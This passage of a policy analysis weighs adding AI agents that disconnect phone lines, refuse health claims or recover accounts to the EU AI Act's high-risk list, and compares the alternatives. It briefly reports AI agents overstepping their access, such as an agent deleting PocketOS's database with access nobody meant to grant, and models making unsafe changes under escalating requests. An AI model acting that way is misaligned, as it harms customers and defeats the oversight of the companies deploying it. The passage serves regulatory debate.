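The main objection to extending the list is that risk depends on probability as well as severity, and nobody has shown that agents often make serious mistakes. Companies publish little about how often their customer-service agents decide wrongly, and benchmarks don't fill that gap. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine models made unsafe changes in 44.4% of tests in which an office user's requests gradually became risky. But this measures how models handle harmful requests, not how accurately they handle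 ordinary complaints.

The lack of recorded incidents proves little, however. The OECD database relies mostly on media coverage, and a wrongly disconnected phone rarely makes the news. The period the Commission studied also ended in May 2025, before the Instagram recovery failure and the deletion of PocketOS's database, and before most companies were using agents at any scale.

Article 7(2) takes reversibility into account, but outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights don't count as easily reversible. That covers a patient who goes without treatment for two months, and probably a household that can't call a doctor, even though the phone company can reconnect its line in minutes.

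The premise for extending the list is therefore plausible for disconnections and health claims. But the Commission requires a "demonstrable and comparable risk", and nobody has yet given it figures that show such a risk.

### Premise 2: the use lies in one of the eight areas

This premise is easy to defend for agents A and C. The Commission can add uses only within the heading of area 5, which covers "access to and enjoyment of" essential services. Telecoms and health insurance are both essential services.

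Agent B is harder to classify. EU telecoms law treats e-mail as a communications service, and somebody who loses an old account may also lose access to a bank or public services. A social media account is less likely to be essential, so if a platform offers both, its account-recovery agent might be high-risk only for e-mail.

Agent E falls within area 2 only if it works in critical infrastructure, and the Commission would still have to widen point 2 beyond physical safety to cover it. That would be a big step, because lawmakers deliberately limited the point to safety components. An agent that runs a garden furniture shop's servers would remain outside area 2. Agent D falls outside all eight areas, so the Commission can't add shopping agents to the list.

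The Commission could add refusals of service to the list without rewriting the law, because Article 7 exists so that it can add uses lawmakers left out. The Parliament and the Council can also block any addition they dislike.

### Premise 3: other law doesn't already deal with it

Critics of the proposal can point to many existing protections. A disconnected customer can demand human intervention under the GDPR, rely on national telecoms rules, and go to an ombudsman. A patient can sue her insurer. The Commission tends to give such protections time to work. When a member state asked whether mental health chatbots should be high-risk, the Commission pointed to the disclosure duty in Article 50 and the ban on manipulation, and decided to see how well those measures work first.

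The first of three replies is that Article 7(2) excludes claims for damages from its test of whether existing law provides effective redress. The patient's right to compensation therefore counts for little, but her right to have the insurer reconsider the claim does count.

Second, under Article 7(2) the Commission must also consider whether existing law prevents the harm, and most of these protections take effect only after somebody complains. The main exception is the GDPR's impact assessment, which normally stays inside the company.

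The third is that lawmakers listed credit scoring even though the GDPR already limited it, as the Court of Justice had confirmed in the SCHUFA case a few months before they adopted the AI Act. Overlap with other law evidently didn't keep a use off the list. The GDPR's protection may also shrink if the proposed change to its contract exception becomes law.

Premise 3 is strongest for health claims, where insurance contracts leave the patient to argue with her insurer while she waits. It is weakest for electricity, because EU law already forbids disconnecting a customer over a matter she has complained about. Lawmakers could extend that rule to phone companies. This would protect customers from mistakes by AI agents, scripts and clerks, and would probably cost less than the Act's high-risk duties.

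### Premise 4: high-risk duties would reduce the harm

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements. An agent's behaviour drifts when it changes during use, for example because the agent stores memories of earlier cases or adjusts its approach based on their results. A provider has to assess a high-risk system before selling it and again after any substantial modification. If nobody can trace how the agent has changed, the provider can't show that the agent in use is still the one it assessed.

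If this is right, adding agent A to the list would effectively ban some versions of it. Supporters of the proposal could accept that, because a phone company can still use an agent that starts each case without memories, runs on a fixed version of its model, and follows instructions that change only after a test. Such an agent is less flexible, but checking whether a customer has paid doesn't require much flexibility.

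Gardhouse and colleagues think the human oversight rules in Article 14 rest on a naive assumption that people can follow what an agent is doing and stop or reverse it. An automatic shutdown works only if somebody has predicted what should trigger it, and undoing an agent's actions requires a safe state to return to. They add that the provider has to specify oversight measures, but that nothing clearly requires the deployer to carry them out.

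These criticisms apply more to an agent that trades shares or edits live software than to agent A. A phone company can hold every disconnection order for 24 hours so that an employee has time to cancel it. The point about deployers also seems too pessimistic for simple measures like this. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, so the phone company must hold the orders if the instructions say so.

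A third objection, from Gardhouse and Oueslati's *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026), is that the Act's accuracy requirement assumes a correct answer, which many tasks lack. Their example is allocating housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention. But the agents in the proposal are among the easier ones to test, because they handle questions such as whether a customer has paid her bill, which has a correct answer, and whether a policy covers an operation, which usually does.

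A more serious weakness of the testing duties is that they don't set a maximum error rate. The provider has to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that the relevant technical standard contains no thresholds. A vendor could declare that its agent wrongly disconnects one customer in 200 and argue that this is appropriate. The phone company would at least know the figure before buying, which it may not today.

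High-risk duties could also lead some companies to replace an agent that takes customers' explanations into account with a script that disconnects everyone after 45 days. The script would stay outside the Act.

Adding a new point to area 5 would also create a drafting problem. The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 applies to users of systems under points 5(b) and 5(c), but it wouldn't automatically extend to the new point. A phone company using a newly listed disconnection agent might therefore not have to carry out the assessment. The Commission could avoid this by widening 5(b) and 5(c) instead. It is already preparing a template for these assessments and is taking comments on it until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

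High-risk duties would probably reduce the harm, mainly by requiring logs, notice to customers and the power to stop an agent. The case for extending the list is good for agents with narrow tasks but poor for general ones.

### The case for a narrow list

People who think agents can cause harm can still oppose adding uses to the list now, because the Commission would be extending rules that nobody has yet tried on the uses already listed.

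A short list is also easier for companies to understand. Even the existing categories are difficult to apply. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. A broad term such as "consequential action" would create many more borderline cases, and small vendors would have to pay lawyers to resolve them.

Authorities also have limited capacity. The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, and only some of them work on enforcement. Supervising hundreds of refund agents could distract it from systems that screen job applicants or assess asylum claims. The benefits of agents also count under Article 7(2). An agent that correctly pays most refunds within a minute may serve customers better than a clerk who replies in three weeks.

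These are convincing arguments against listing every agent that can spend money or change an account. They are weaker against adding one or two entries to area 5, which would use the existing concept of an essential service and affect a limited group of companies.

### The alternatives compared

| Option | Who decides | Test agents it could reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a use to area 5 | Commission, subject to objection | A and C, perhaps B | Little data on how often agents err |
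| Create a new area | Parliament and Council | All five | Slow, and hard to define |
| Tie duties to an agent's permissions | Parliament and Council | All five | Agents may have access that nobody meant to give them |
| Improve standards and guidance | Standards bodies and the AI Office | Only versions already on the list | Leaves the list as it is |
| Change nothing | Nobody | None | Relies on victims to complain |

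The Commission has to report by 2 August 2028 on whether Annex III needs new or wider areas. It can't add a new area itself, so the Parliament and the Council would have to pass an amendment, and companies would need time to adapt. Duties for shopping agents are therefore unlikely to arrive by this route before about 2030.

Lawmakers can move faster if they want to. The Commission's review identified one clear gap in the Act's bans, on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, and lawmakers have since closed it. But they were already working on that ban before the review ended, and there is no comparable pressure over phone bills.

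**Duties tied to permissions.** Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules for agents should take account of each agent's tools, permissions and interfaces. Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, reaches a related conclusion from the intended-purpose test. A purpose such as "helping users" is too broad to reveal any particular risk, and a narrower one would misdescribe a general agent. Faroldi proposes a separate risk assessment for agents that would measure how likely an agent is to break fixed rules over a whole run of actions. For agent A, one rule could be never to disconnect a customer who owes nothing.

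A law could require a log, a daily limit and a way to undo mistakes for any agent that can, without approval, move other people's money, end their contracts, lock their accounts or delete their data. These duties would have to fall mainly on the deployer, which decides what the agent can access. They could be much lighter than the full high-risk regime.

The main difficulty is that an agent may have more access than its company meant to grant, as in the PocketOS case. The law would have to cover whatever an agent can actually reach, which companies often don't know. Finding out would be useful in itself, but expensive.

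California and New York instead base their rules on the size of the developer. This avoids having to classify systems, but as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, it can miss capable agents from small companies. The vendor behind agent A, for example, may well have only 20 employees.

Gardhouse and Oueslati want the technical standards for high-risk systems to explain how human oversight, data management and accuracy should work for agents. They also want the AI Office to tell model developers how to assess the risks of agents that others build on their models. Both would make the existing rules easier to follow, and clear standards would also weaken the objection that agents can't comply with the high-risk duties. But neither proposal would protect a disconnected customer unless the agent were already on the high-risk list.

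Of these options, a narrow addition to area 5 is the most realistic in the next two years, but duties tied to permissions would fit agents better in the long run. The Commission should wait for better evidence before making the addition, but it could start collecting that evidence now. Uuk reports that on 16 November 2026 the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies, civil society and others, discussed agents as a possible subject for its future work. Telecoms ombudsmen and insurance complaints bodies already hear from people whose lines were disconnected or claims refused, and they could start recording whether an AI agent made the decision.
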